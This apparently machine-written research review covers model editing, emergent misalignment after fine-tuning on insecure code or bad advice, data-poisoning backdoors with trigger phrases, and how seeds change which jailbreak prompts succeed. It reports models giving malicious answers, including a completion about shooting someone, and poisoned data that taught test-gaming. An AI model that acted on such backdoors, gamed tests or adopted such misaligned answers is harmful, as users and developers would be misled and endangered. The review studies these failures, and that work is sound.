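| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | Perplexity | Rise in average error |
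|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.75% | 9.80 | 0 |
| Noise with the norm of an edit update | 62.5% | 9.90 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 edits, gentle LoRA | 62.75% | 28.96 | 0.107 |
| 1,000 edits, MEMIT | 60.5% | 11.49 | 0.102 |
| 1,000 edits, AlphaEdit | 27.5% | 30.70 | 0.164 |
| Strongest noise | 37.25% | 25.97 | 0.088 |

MEMIT extends ROME to several layers and many facts at once. AlphaEdit restricts each update to directions that should not affect existing knowledge. The gentle LoRA is ordinary fine-tuning on one fact at a time, with cautious settings.

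The gentle LoRA did not change the model's MMLU score, but it raised the average error about 20 times as much as noise of the same norm in the same layers did. In the quarter of decisions where the model was most confident, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. The direction of the weight change mattered much more than its norm, as it does in fine-tuning generally.

The unchanged MMLU score may hide changes to many individual answers. All the MMLU scores are multiples of 0.25%, which suggests that the test had 400 questions and the model got 251 right both times. Its perplexity also tripled. The strongest noise brought perplexity to a similar level and raised the average error by 0.088, not far below the LoRA's 0.107. Most of the twentyfold difference is therefore gone when the comparison matches perplexity instead of norm, although that noise also severely lowered the MMLU score. MEMIT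 is the more convincing case because it raised the error almost as much with a perplexity of only 11.49.

Averaging also made the harm easy to miss. In a pilot with LoRA, the margin on false passages fell by a mean of 2.70 but a median of 6.06. Some facts with very negative margins moved up while most others moved down, so the changes partly cancelled in the mean. The standard deviation of the margins shrank from 12.08 to 5.56, so the model treated different facts more alike. The direction of the median shift didn't predict the harm either. The gentle LoRA made the model less likely to follow a passage and MEMIT made it more likely to, but average error rose by about 0.10 in both.

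Anand also ran a search test that gave every model the same retrieved documents. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% after the gentle LoRA and to 45.4% after MEMIT. Every question came with a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one, so this was a stress test. Documents would conflict less often in ordinary use.

### The same edits in a different order

Anand's random seeds changed only the order of the 1,000 edits. On Qwen, the order made little difference with MEMIT, which raised average error by 0.102 under one order and 0.107 under another. On Mistral-7B, the gentle LoRA raised average error by 0.047, 0.090 and 0.149, a threefold spread. These are too few runs to estimate how much harm an unlucky order could do.

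The damage AlphaEdit did to Qwen depended on the order. The model's MMLU scores after the three orders were 27.5%, 24.5% and 51.75%, and its perplexities were 31, 1,766 and 15. The first two scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, so a team that tried only the third order would have seen a weakened model but not how much worse the damage could be.

In Anand's main comparison, three of the five pairings of model and method ended at chance on MMLU: AlphaEdit on Qwen, MEMIT on Mistral and a more aggressive LoRA on Mistral. Anand used the settings supplied with MEMIT and AlphaEdit, except for a smaller sample to estimate C. Edit success stayed at 1.00 and locality looked normal throughout, so a model can evidently learn to complete 1,000 sentences as instructed while losing almost all its other abilities.

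Yang and colleagues recommend perplexity as a quick check after each edit, and it easily detects the single-edit collapses. It was less dependable in Anand's control experiment, which used MEMIT to give each subject another fact's answer. MMLU fell to 28.25%, close to chance, but perplexity rose only to 14.65. The gentle LoRA had kept its full MMLU score at twice that perplexity.

### Geometry as an explanation

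Ren and colleagues offer a geometric explanation of why a local edit can have wide effects. Collect a layer's outputs for n texts and find the independent directions along which they vary. Direction j has a typical size of σⱼ/√n, where σⱼ is its singular value. If an edit shifts the output by cⱼ along that direction, the relative change is

Rⱼ = |cⱼ| / (σⱼ/√n).

In layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, measured on 100,000 texts, the typical size is about 1 in the strongest direction and 0.000000024 in the weakest. A shift of 0.001 is therefore 0.1% of the typical size in the strongest direction and about 42,000 times the typical size in the weakest. Ren and colleagues argue that such distortions pass through the later layers and harm unrelated abilities, and that they add up over repeated edits.

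The mathematics is sound but proves little, because dividing by a tiny number gives a large one, and the model may not use its weakest directions. Ren and colleagues call the theory a falsifiable hypothesis and acknowledge that a large relative change need not alter behaviour. As evidence, they report that edits were less reliable when the relative change was larger, with rank correlations of −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.86 for ROME. For AlphaEdit the correlation was −0.20, indistinguishable from zero. Distortion and failure both grow with the number of edits, so they would correlate even if neither caused the other. The p-values also imply that each method was measured only nine times.

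A rival account holds that a model is most vulnerable in the strongest singular directions of its weight matrices rather than the weakest. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of Llama3-8B into singular directions. The strongest directions, which held just 5% of the sum of the singular values, were enough to recover 62.6% of the model's performance on language tests. Noise of the same norm did severe damage when added to the strongest groups of directions and almost none when added to the weakest.

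Neither account is needed to explain the single-edit collapses. Ren and colleagues assume small edits, but the faulty ROME updates were hundreds of times too large, and fixing the code stopped the collapses without changing the model's geometry.

Anand's noise experiment is a better test, and it favours Zhang and colleagues. Random noise changes the weights along weak directions as well as strong ones. If any small change along a weak direction were dangerous, noise with the same norm as an edit should have done noticeable harm, but it did hardly any. Ren and colleagues could reply that edits make larger changes along those directions, but their theory explicitly does not assume this. The result fits Zhang and colleagues' account because only a small part of the noise's norm lies along the few dominant directions.

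Their account also has gaps. They applied 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama3-8B in 20 rounds and tracked how far the dominant directions had moved. Performance began to fall quickly after round 10, but their overall measure of the dominant directions dropped sharply only after about round 15. If the movement of those directions caused the collapse, we would expect the measure to drop first. Anand also found that MEMIT's update to any single layer had almost no effect on the spread of the margins, while the updates to the five layers together reduced it by 38%. An analysis of one weight matrix at a time could miss this kind of damage.

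Zhang and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from removing every component of each update that overlapped with the dominant directions. With this filter, MEMIT still had an efficacy of 83% on Llama3-8B after 10,000 edits, while MEMIT without it had failed. But the filter also makes the updates smaller, which may account for part of the benefit.

### The update rule

The way successive edits combine matters at least as much as the geometry. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, start from the observation that models tolerate thousands of edits much better when an editor computes them together. For all the edits so far, their method finds the change Δ that minimizes

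λ₁ × (error on the new facts) + λ₂ × (error on the old knowledge),

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. They derived a rule that takes the edits one at a time but arrives at the same weights as if it had fitted them all at once. This equivalence is exact for a single edited layer and can fail when edits to one layer change the keys of the next.

They also derived an upper limit on how much editing can add to the norm of the weights. For methods that ignore earlier edits, the limit grows in proportion to the number of edits, so it is ten times as high after 10,000 edits as after 1,000. For methods that take earlier edits into account, it grows with the logarithm of the number of edits, rising about 29% over the same range. For the new rule, it stays constant. These limits assume that keys and gaps stay bounded, which stops being true as a model nears collapse, so the limits can't be used to predict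 when it will collapse.

Two results count against Ren and colleagues' conclusion that the damage is largely independent of the editing algorithm. With the new rule, Qwen3-8B scored 72.5% on MMLU after 1,000 edits and 70.5% after 10,000, with 91% of the edits still in place. In some of Anand's runs, AlphaEdit left Qwen2.5-7B with an MMLU score of 22.75% when it processed the 1,000 edits in batches of 50, but 57.5% when it used batches of 200.

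The new rule preserved general ability but did not keep the edits local. On CounterFact, Liu and colleagues define locality as the share of unrelated prompts for which the model keeps its original output. It was 11.3% after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000, and the model gave the new fact for only about half of the paraphrased prompts. MMLU held up despite the very low locality, the reverse of Anand's collapsed models, in which locality looked normal while MMLU was at chance.

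## Can a few training examples change a model's behaviour broadly?

A few hundred training examples can change how a model answers unrelated questions. In nearly all known cases, though, researchers wrote or selected the examples on purpose. There is much less evidence about what happens when a random handful of ordinary examples changes.

### How one example reaches the weights

A training step moves the weights a short way against the average gradient of a batch of examples:

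θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (η/B) × Σ ∇ℓₙ(θₜ)

The sum is over the B examples in the batch, and η is the learning rate. The gradient ∇ℓₙ points in the direction in which the loss on example n rises fastest. An example changes the weights directly only when it is in the batch, but that change also affects later steps.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) gives a formula for how that difference changes. If the loss has constant curvature λ along some direction, each later training step with learning rate η multiplies the difference in that direction by 1 − ηλ. With ηλ = 0.01, less than 1% of the difference is left after 500 steps. If the loss curves downwards and ηλ = −0.01, the difference grows 145-fold over the same number of steps.

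The sure way to find out what an example contributed is to retrain without it, but that is too slow to repeat for thousands of examples. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the result with a method from statistics. Let θ̂ be the weights that minimize the average loss L over n examples, and θ̂₋z the weights that minimize it without example z. Then

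θ̂₋z − θ̂ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The loss on a test example changes by about

(1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

An example that the model fits badly has a large gradient and therefore more influence. Influence is also greater in directions where the other examples barely constrain the weights, because H⁻¹ magnifies the gradient in those directions.

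The simplest case is a model whose only parameter, θ, is the average of 100 measurements z, fitted with the loss ½(θ − z)². Suppose the average is 0 and one measurement is 50. The formula predicts that removing that measurement shifts the average by −0.5, and the true shift is −0.505. Koh and Liang also found that the predictions closely matched the results of retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits.

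### What a first-order estimate misses

The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest point of a strictly convex loss, one shaped like a single bowl. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) identifies this as a weakness, since the loss of a deep network is not convex. According to *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026), later work found that influence calculations on deep networks can track something other than the result of retraining.

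Even for a smooth function, a first-order estimate simply extends the slope at the current point. Suppose (an invented case) that k bad examples in the training set give a model a harmful-answer rate of

1 / (1 + exp(−(k − 50)/2)).

The rate is below 1% with k = 40 bad examples and above 99% with k = 60. The curve is almost flat at k = 60, so a first-order estimate is that removing 20 bad examples would lower the rate by 7 percentage points, but the actual drop is 99 points. Real training may also have such thresholds. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) predicts that an example's influence changes during training and peaks when the model switches abruptly from one kind of solution to another.

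A first-order estimate also adds up the effects of separate examples, so it leaves out any effect that occurs only when two kinds of example are combined.

Finally, a training example can affect the average outcome and the tail differently. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained small networks many times on the same data and looked at the whole distribution of results. In a toy curve-fitting task, removing one particular data point shifted the mean prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. When they searched for the examples with the largest effect on the mean, they found a different point.

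### Dropping a little data on purpose

In ordinary statistics, influence scores can show how much a conclusion depends on a few data points. Checking every way to drop four points out of 400 would require more than a billion analyses. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, instead compute each point's influence score once and use the scores to pick the points whose removal is predicted to move the result furthest in a chosen direction. They then drop those points and rerun the analysis. This shows that the result can change by at least that much, although the search may miss a set whose removal would change it more.

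One of their cases is a trial of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The estimated effect on business profit was −$4.55 per two weeks, with a standard error of $5.88. Removing one particular household changed the estimate to +$0.40, and removing 15 households changed it to +$7.03, which was statistically significant. The change of sign means little because the original estimate was indistinguishable from zero, but the significant result after removing 15 households is more worrying.

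More data doesn't remove this sensitivity. Let σ be the standard error times √N, where N is the number of data points. If the influence scores are normally distributed, dropping the worst 1% of the points shifts the estimate by about 0.027σ, whatever N is. To first order, dropping a random 1% typically shifts it by σ√(0.0099/N).

| | N = 10,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.01σ | 0.001σ |
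| Typical shift, random 1% dropped | 0.001σ | 0.0001σ |
| Shift, worst 1% dropped | 0.027σ | 0.027σ |

With a million data points, the worst choice therefore matters about 270 times as much as a typical random one.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, applied the method to Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes. Dropping two of 57,477 votes changed which model came first. In both votes, a version of GPT-4 had lost to a model ranked below fortieth. The chance of picking that pair at random is about one in 1.7 billion.

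These models all have few parameters and a well-behaved loss. For language models, the evidence has to come from training them on different data.

### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes their two controls, fine-tuning on secure code and fine-tuning on insecure code that the requests framed as educational. Neither produced the effect, so it depended on both the flaws and the context in which the model supplied them.

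The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on which questions are asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the well-known figure of 20% comes from eight questions chosen because their answers had turned out to be interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models and had them complete 240 unfinished sentences. A separate language model scored each completion from 0 to 10 for alignment. Because any fine-tuning can weaken alignment somewhat, they measured emergent misalignment as the difference in scores between models trained on insecure code and models trained on secure code. The effect reappeared in GPT-4o but varied across the open models, and in three of them it was significant with only one of two random seeds.

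| Model | Weights | Loss of alignment (points out of 10, mean of two runs) | Runs with a significant loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.7 | 2 of 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.1 | 2 of 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.8 | 1 of 2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 1.5 | 1 of 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.7 | 1 of 2 |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | – | 0 of 2 |

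*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell in all four large models tested, including GPT-4.1 and the newer Qwen3.5-397B. Large models seem more susceptible to training on insecure code, but smaller models can also become misaligned. Using other training data, researchers have produced 40% misaligned answers in a model with 14 billion weights.

In one DeepSeek-V3.1 training run, alignment stayed almost level for the first eight of 40 steps and then fell sharply. By step eight the model had seen about 1,000 examples and learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill. Stopping there would have avoided most of the harm, but an estimate of the data's influence based on those eight steps would not have reflected the later fall in alignment.

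Here too, the average loss can be small even when some answers are severely misaligned. Qwen3-235B's loss of about one point could come from one answer in ten falling from 10 to 0. When asked to complete a sentence about being betrayed, DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them. Even if only 6% of answers were misaligned, a service that answered a million such questions would give 60,000 misaligned answers.

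### How much bad data it takes

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car repair and other subjects. Correct advice on the same subjects did not cause it. They then mixed correct and incorrect answers in training sets of 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice (1,500 examples) was subtly wrong, or when 75% of the code (4,500 examples) was insecure, so the effect took more than a few bad examples in these experiments.

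Wang and colleagues split GPT-4o's activations into features, directions that often correspond to recognizable concepts. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", is active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Its activity rose clearly when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was incorrect and the misalignment score was still zero. Adding this feature to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the activations of misaligned models suppressed such answers.

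This suggests why narrow data can have broad effects. If playing a malicious character makes thousands of different bad answers more likely, the gradients from training on those answers share a component that strengthens the character. This component adds up across examples, while the components specific to each example partly cancel. The strengthened character then also affects answers on other subjects.

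The change was easy to reverse. About 35 further training steps, with four examples each, reduced GPT-4o's misalignment score to 0.1% when the examples were secure code and to 0.5% when they were correct health advice. The paper gives the number of examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours were still above their original level after 180 steps.

A model may also score zero for misalignment because the test used the wrong prompts. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations looked aligned on the standard questions at every mixing ratio. They gave misaligned answers when the system prompt concerned coding, and did so more often as the share of insecure code rose. OpenAI's thresholds of 25% and 75% therefore apply to its own test questions, and the thresholds could be lower with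 other prompts.

### Good answers that transfer badly

Fine-tuning can cause harm even when every training example is good, because a good answer in one setting can be bad in another. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four models with three to eight billion weights on sets of 1,000 appropriate answers. One set contained advice to researchers to keep and share their data. After training on this set, the models gave similar advice about app users' private data.

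| Training answers | Test questions | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting farm animals by sex | Equal treatment of men and women | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Users' privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Describing dangerous acts, such as animals leaping from cliffs | People's physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

The damage was mostly confined to the matching subject, unlike in emergent misalignment. At most 2% of the fine-tuned models' answers to the standard questions for emergent misalignment were misaligned, so the models would probably have passed a general safety test. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help with the privacy problem, but adding 50 good answers about privacy brought the rate back to its original level. However, a developer has to know which subject is at risk before writing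 such answers.

Bakman and colleagues think this happens because a change to a layer's weights shifts its output in similar ways for questions with similar activations. The privacy questions had activations close to those of the training questions. When the researchers made the two sets of activations less similar during training, misalignment fell in most settings.

The rates are high partly because a language model wrote each test question to match a training example, and a second model made the questions harder. Rewording the privacy questions lowered the rates, but they stayed well above the original models' rates. The experiment shows that training on harmless data can raise these rates, but users' ordinary questions would seldom match the training data so closely.

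### Poisoned data and clean data

In data poisoning, someone plants training examples to give a model behaviour that its developers don't want. Often the aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the training data. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 were not. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens. The number of poisoned examples was also the main factor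 when the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

A likely reason is that training on clean text, which lacks the trigger, does little to change what the model does after the trigger. Long further training on clean data did slowly weaken one of the backdoors. The largest of these models is small by current standards, so the number may not stay constant for the most capable ones.

Adding clean training data can make poisoned data more effective. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) first tested this with a harmless behaviour, answering in German. A model instructed to speak German wrote the poisoned data, 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Qwen3-8B never answered in German after training on these lists alone, or after training only on ordinary lists for other users. After training on the 5,000 lists together with 100,000 ordinary ones, it answered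 Michael in German 72% of the time but never answered other users in German. Extra training steps on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task and the name always occur together, and the model attributes the German to the task. Clean examples of the same task show that the task isn't responsible, which leaves the name. The strength of the backdoor is then

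L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n꜀)),

where nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples and q measures how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to changing its response to the task and to the name. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03. The formula fails in one respect, because a sufficiently large amount of poison did work without clean data in some runs.

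The effect was smaller for misalignment. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming its tests under a system prompt with instructions to do so. Developers use such prompts in training so that the model will associate the bad behaviour with the prompt and not show it otherwise. Under that prompt, 4.3% of the model's answers were misaligned before this training, 6.7% after training on poisoned examples alone, and 15.7% when clean examples replaced most of the poisoned ones. Under an ordinary prompt, the rate stayed at about 4.5%. These figures are the highest rates reached during each run, so they may overstate the rate at the end of training.

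In other experiments, clean data weakened a poison, and in Clarke and colleagues' own tests, clean maths problems did not strengthen it. The effect of clean data seems to depend on whether the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones closely enough to provide a contrast. A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless. Adding up separate influence scores could lead to the same mistake.

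### Chosen examples and random ones

There is strong evidence that a few training examples can have a large effect on a model. The 250 poisoned documents are the clearest case because they had the same effect on models of very different sizes.

Results from selected examples don't show that randomly chosen examples often matter greatly. Few studies have compared the two kinds, but Bakman and colleagues did so with Dolly, a public collection of instructions and answers. They picked 391 harmless examples in which the answer chooses between options, such as which vehicle to avoid if one fears a flat tyre. Models trained on these examples became more willing to choose between groups of people, for instance when asked which job applicants to avoid. Training on 391 random examples from the same collection increased this willingness less. Fine-tuning in general can weaken a model's safeguards, even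 when the data is harmless, but this doesn't mean that one random sample is much worse than another.

None of these experiments tested the claim that tail risk depends on, that a random change to the data *occasionally* does great harm. Testing it would require fine-tuning a model many times, each time on a new random sample of ordinary data, and counting the bad results. Most of the researchers instead fixed the data and repeated each run two or three times.

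The chance of a bad sample also depends on how errors enter the data. If 1% of all available health advice is wrong and a company draws 6,000 examples independently, it will get about 60 wrong ones, give or take 8, and has practically no chance of reaching the 1,500 at which OpenAI saw misalignment. Suppose the company instead buys 1,500 examples from each of four suppliers, and each supplier has a 1% chance of delivering only wrong answers. The expected share of wrong answers is still 1%, but the chance of reaching 1,500 is almost 4%.

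## How much do training runs differ when only the random seed changes?

In the main experiment on harmless data, changing only the random seed moved a model's safety score by at most nine percentage points. The differences can be larger when training has barely enough data to teach a skill, or when we compare which harmful requests succeed instead of how many.

### Harmless data, five seeds

Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on versions of two public collections of instructions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca, without safety-related questions. They trained each of the four pairings of model and collection with five seeds and saved the model after each of five passes through the data, for a total of 100 saved models. Another 50 came from a control experiment in which they trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions.

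The widest gap between seeds, the 73% against 82% mentioned earlier, came from Llama after four passes through Dolly and amounts to about 40 of the 440 harmful requests. This test sampled the models' words at random, but that alone would typically spread five scores over less than five points, so the seed probably contributed. Still, this was the most extreme of 20 comparisons, and with that many, chance is more likely to make at least one gap unusually wide.

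Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case. Harmfulness therefore varied between seeds around a higher average, with no rare catastrophe like the collapses after single edits. Even with the least harmful of the five seeds, the model fulfilled nearly three-quarters of the requests. Training on Llama's own answers did much less harm, so the data mattered more than the seed.

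The variation between seeds is large enough to mislead researchers who train only one model. On average, the Llama models were more harmful at temperature 0.7 than at zero, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with a single run could have concluded the opposite.

### Misalignment with one seed but not the other

Betley, Tan and colleagues noticed that the strength of emergent misalignment varied between models trained identically except for the random seed. In *Open problems in emergent misalignment* (2025), they advise training "at least a couple models" for every set-up.

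In their experiments with insecure code, Schreiber and Goldstein trained each of 12 open models twice, and only two models became significantly misaligned both times. For the five that did so at least once, the table gives the loss of alignment in each run, out of 10 points, and the last saved step, out of about 40, with no significant loss.

| Model | Loss, first seed | Loss, second seed | Last safe step, first seed | Last safe step, second seed |
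|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 | 8 | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | 24 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 | – | 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 | – | 36 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 | – | 32 |

The two seeds differ less than the number of inconsistent models suggests. In all three of those models, the run without a significant result also moved towards misalignment. Llama-3.1-70B's drop of 0.99 points was not significant, while Qwen3-235B's drop of 1.02 was, so some of the inconsistency probably comes from noise in the test. The second seed also did more harm in all five models. The same seed would be worse in all five by chance one time in 16, but perhaps each seed put the examples in the same order for every model and one order was worse.

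Stopping early avoided most of this harm. In five of the seven misaligned runs, the last safe model had already learned at least 90% of the insecure-coding skill, and the average over all seven was 93%. But when to stop depended on the seed. A developer who chose step 24 from the first Qwen3-235B run would have stopped the second run too late. The second run had learned only 75% of the skill by its own last safe step.

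Early stopping worked less well with other training data and other prompts. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all became misaligned, and stopping early never prevented this while preserving 90% of task performance. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

### Similar averages, different weak points

Two models can fulfil the same number of harmful requests but differ in which ones they fulfil. Suppose each fulfils 10 out of 100, and only five are common to both. If a developer found and fixed all ten failures in the first model, then applied the same fixes to the second, the second would still fulfil five harmful requests.

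Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much such weak points differ between runs. They began with 75 public models of one billion weights each. There were three models for each of 25 pre-training datasets, and those three differed only in their pre-training seed. They then trained every model twice on the same instruction and safety examples (post-training), in a different order each time, which produced 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and another model, WildGuard, judged which answers were refusals.

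Each of the 150 models thus has a profile of 3,212 non-refusal rates, and the correlation between two profiles measures how far the same prompts succeed on both models. Because 20 answers give only a rough estimate of each rate, even two identical models would correlate at less than one. To correct for this, Chang and colleagues split each model's answers into odd- and even-numbered ones and correlated the two halves. If that correlation is h, the reliability of all 20 answers is

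ρ = 2h / (1 + h),

and the corrected correlation between models a and b is

r / √(ρₐ × ρ_b),

where r is the correlation before correction. For example, if h is 0.9 for both models, their reliability is 0.947, and an observed correlation of 0.77 becomes 0.81.

| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Prompts that succeed at least 90% of the time on one model and also do so on the other | Same best attack template |
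|---|---|---|---|
| The same pre-trained model | 0.984 | 75.0% | 67% |
| Only the pre-training data | 0.811 | 60.9% | 27% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | – |

Changing the post-training seed had little effect on which prompts succeeded. Changing the pre-training seed had a much larger effect, and changing the pre-training data as well increased it only slightly. The three changes ranked in the same order for all 25 sets of data.

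The last column concerns 91 attack templates, wordings that an attacker can combine with different requests. The template that worked best on one model stayed the best in only 27% of model pairs after a new pre-training seed, and in 67% after a new post-training seed. Some of these changes are probably noise, since each template's score rests on only 5 to 24 prompts. The order of two templates was more stable when one had a clear lead. If the lead was 10 to 20 points, a new post-training seed reversed the order 2.2% of the time and a new pre-training seed 25.3% of the time.

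Different runs still shared many weak points. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on others. The prompts succeeded 99.4% as often on a model with the same pre-training, and 93.1% as often on a model from another run with the same data. Knowing one model's weak points therefore helps an attacker considerably against related models, even though the single best attack usually differs.

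Reusing a seed does not reproduce a model's weak points. Chang and colleagues repeated one pre-training run twice with its original seed, on their own hardware. The average correlation among the three models was 0.844. For the same data, it was 0.814 with different seeds and 0.985 with the same pre-trained model. Small irregularities in GPU arithmetic seem to be enough to make a long training run produce a different model.

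Correlation doesn't measure how often a model fails overall. Two models would correlate perfectly even if one complied exactly twice as often as the other on every prompt, so Chang and colleagues analysed the average non-refusal rate separately. The choice of pre-training data accounted for 49% of the variance between models, the pre-training run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%, all with wide margins of error. When they compared two datasets using one model from each, the result contradicted the six-model averages 23.4% of the time.

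The post-training result is the relevant one for tail risk from small weight changes, because a new pre-training seed produces an entirely different set of weights. The correlation of 0.984 suggests that reordering the training examples usually leaves a model with the same weak points. But it is an average over pairs of small models, so an occasional pair could have differed far more. The pattern also held for models of 150 and 300 million weights, though larger ones remain untested.

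### Runs that fall into two groups

A mean over seeds is most misleading when some runs succeed and others fail completely. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained models with 80 to 250 seeds per setting, enough to see the whole distribution of outcomes.

In one experiment, small models learned to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted two rules, a correct one based on grammatical structure and a shortcut based on word order. On test sentences where the rules gave different answers, most models with six layers scored 100% and some scored 0%. Models with three layers clustered around 70%. If 70% of the six-layer models had scored 100% and the rest 0%, both sizes would have had a mean of about 70%, even though no six-layer model would have scored close to that.

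With two groups, the mean is

p × (mean of successful runs) + (1 − p) × (mean of failed runs),

where p is the share of successful runs. Suppose successful runs score 90 and failed ones 0. Raising p from 0.45 to 0.55 moves the mean only from 40.5 to 49.5, while the most common score jumps from 0 to 90. Zhao and colleagues argue that this is why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. A researcher who trains one model of each size sees a jump when the underlying change is a gradual rise in the chance of success.

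They found the same split in a pre-trained language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They replaced its final attention layer and its output layer with random weights, then trained 80 copies on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the data, one group of copies scored near 0% on MMLU because they hadn't learned to answer with a valid option. The other group scored at least 25%, which is what guessing would give. With 5% questions, most copies failed to learn the answer format, and with more than 20%, nearly all learned it. So the outcome depended on the seed when there was only just enough question data.

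The two groups were still there when Zhao and colleagues measured the probability of the correct answer, so scoring answers as right or wrong did not create them. But the distribution of training loss across the 80 seeds had a single smooth peak, so a developer who monitored only the training loss would have seen no sign that the copies had split into two groups.

Randomizing whole layers is a harsher change than ordinary fine-tuning, and none of these tests measured refusals. Ordinary training shows hints of similar splits. In the Greek fine-tuning by Kirouane and Petrocheilos, one run scored 68.7 and the other two scored about 76. The low-scoring run omitted the requested final line in 41% of its answers, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect an occasional failure, but three runs are too few to tell.

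The evidence on pre-training from scratch is mixed. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), five of eight small models reached perplexities between 19.0 and 19.7, while the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers 50 runs, ten for each of five model sizes up to 410 million weights. Training was highly consistent overall, with some outliers.

### Telling the seed from noise in the test

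Two runs can also score differently because of the test. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), a study of defences against harmful fine-tuning, reports refusal rates of 20% and 40% for two runs of the same recipe. That is a difference of two answers on a ten-prompt test, and the models chose their words by random sampling. The recipe's overall score was 72 in one run and 81 in the other. A rival scored 82, so whether the recipe looked clearly worse or about as good depended on chance.

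Larsen's *The Instability of Safety* shows how much answers vary when the weights stay fixed. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion weights, using five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. A sampling seed affects only which words the model picks. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received different labels in different runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer's label matched the majority label of all 20 answers 92.5% of the time. The majority label of three answers matched it 95.1% of the time, and the majority label of ten answers matched it 97.8% of the time.

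Some of the label changes come from the judge. At temperature zero, a model often gave exactly the same text five times, so any difference in the labels for those texts came from the judge. Larsen found such differences in only 1 of 643 of these requests with Llama, but in 9 of 154 with Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B had 81 requests with changing labels at that temperature, so the judge alone caused at least nine of them.

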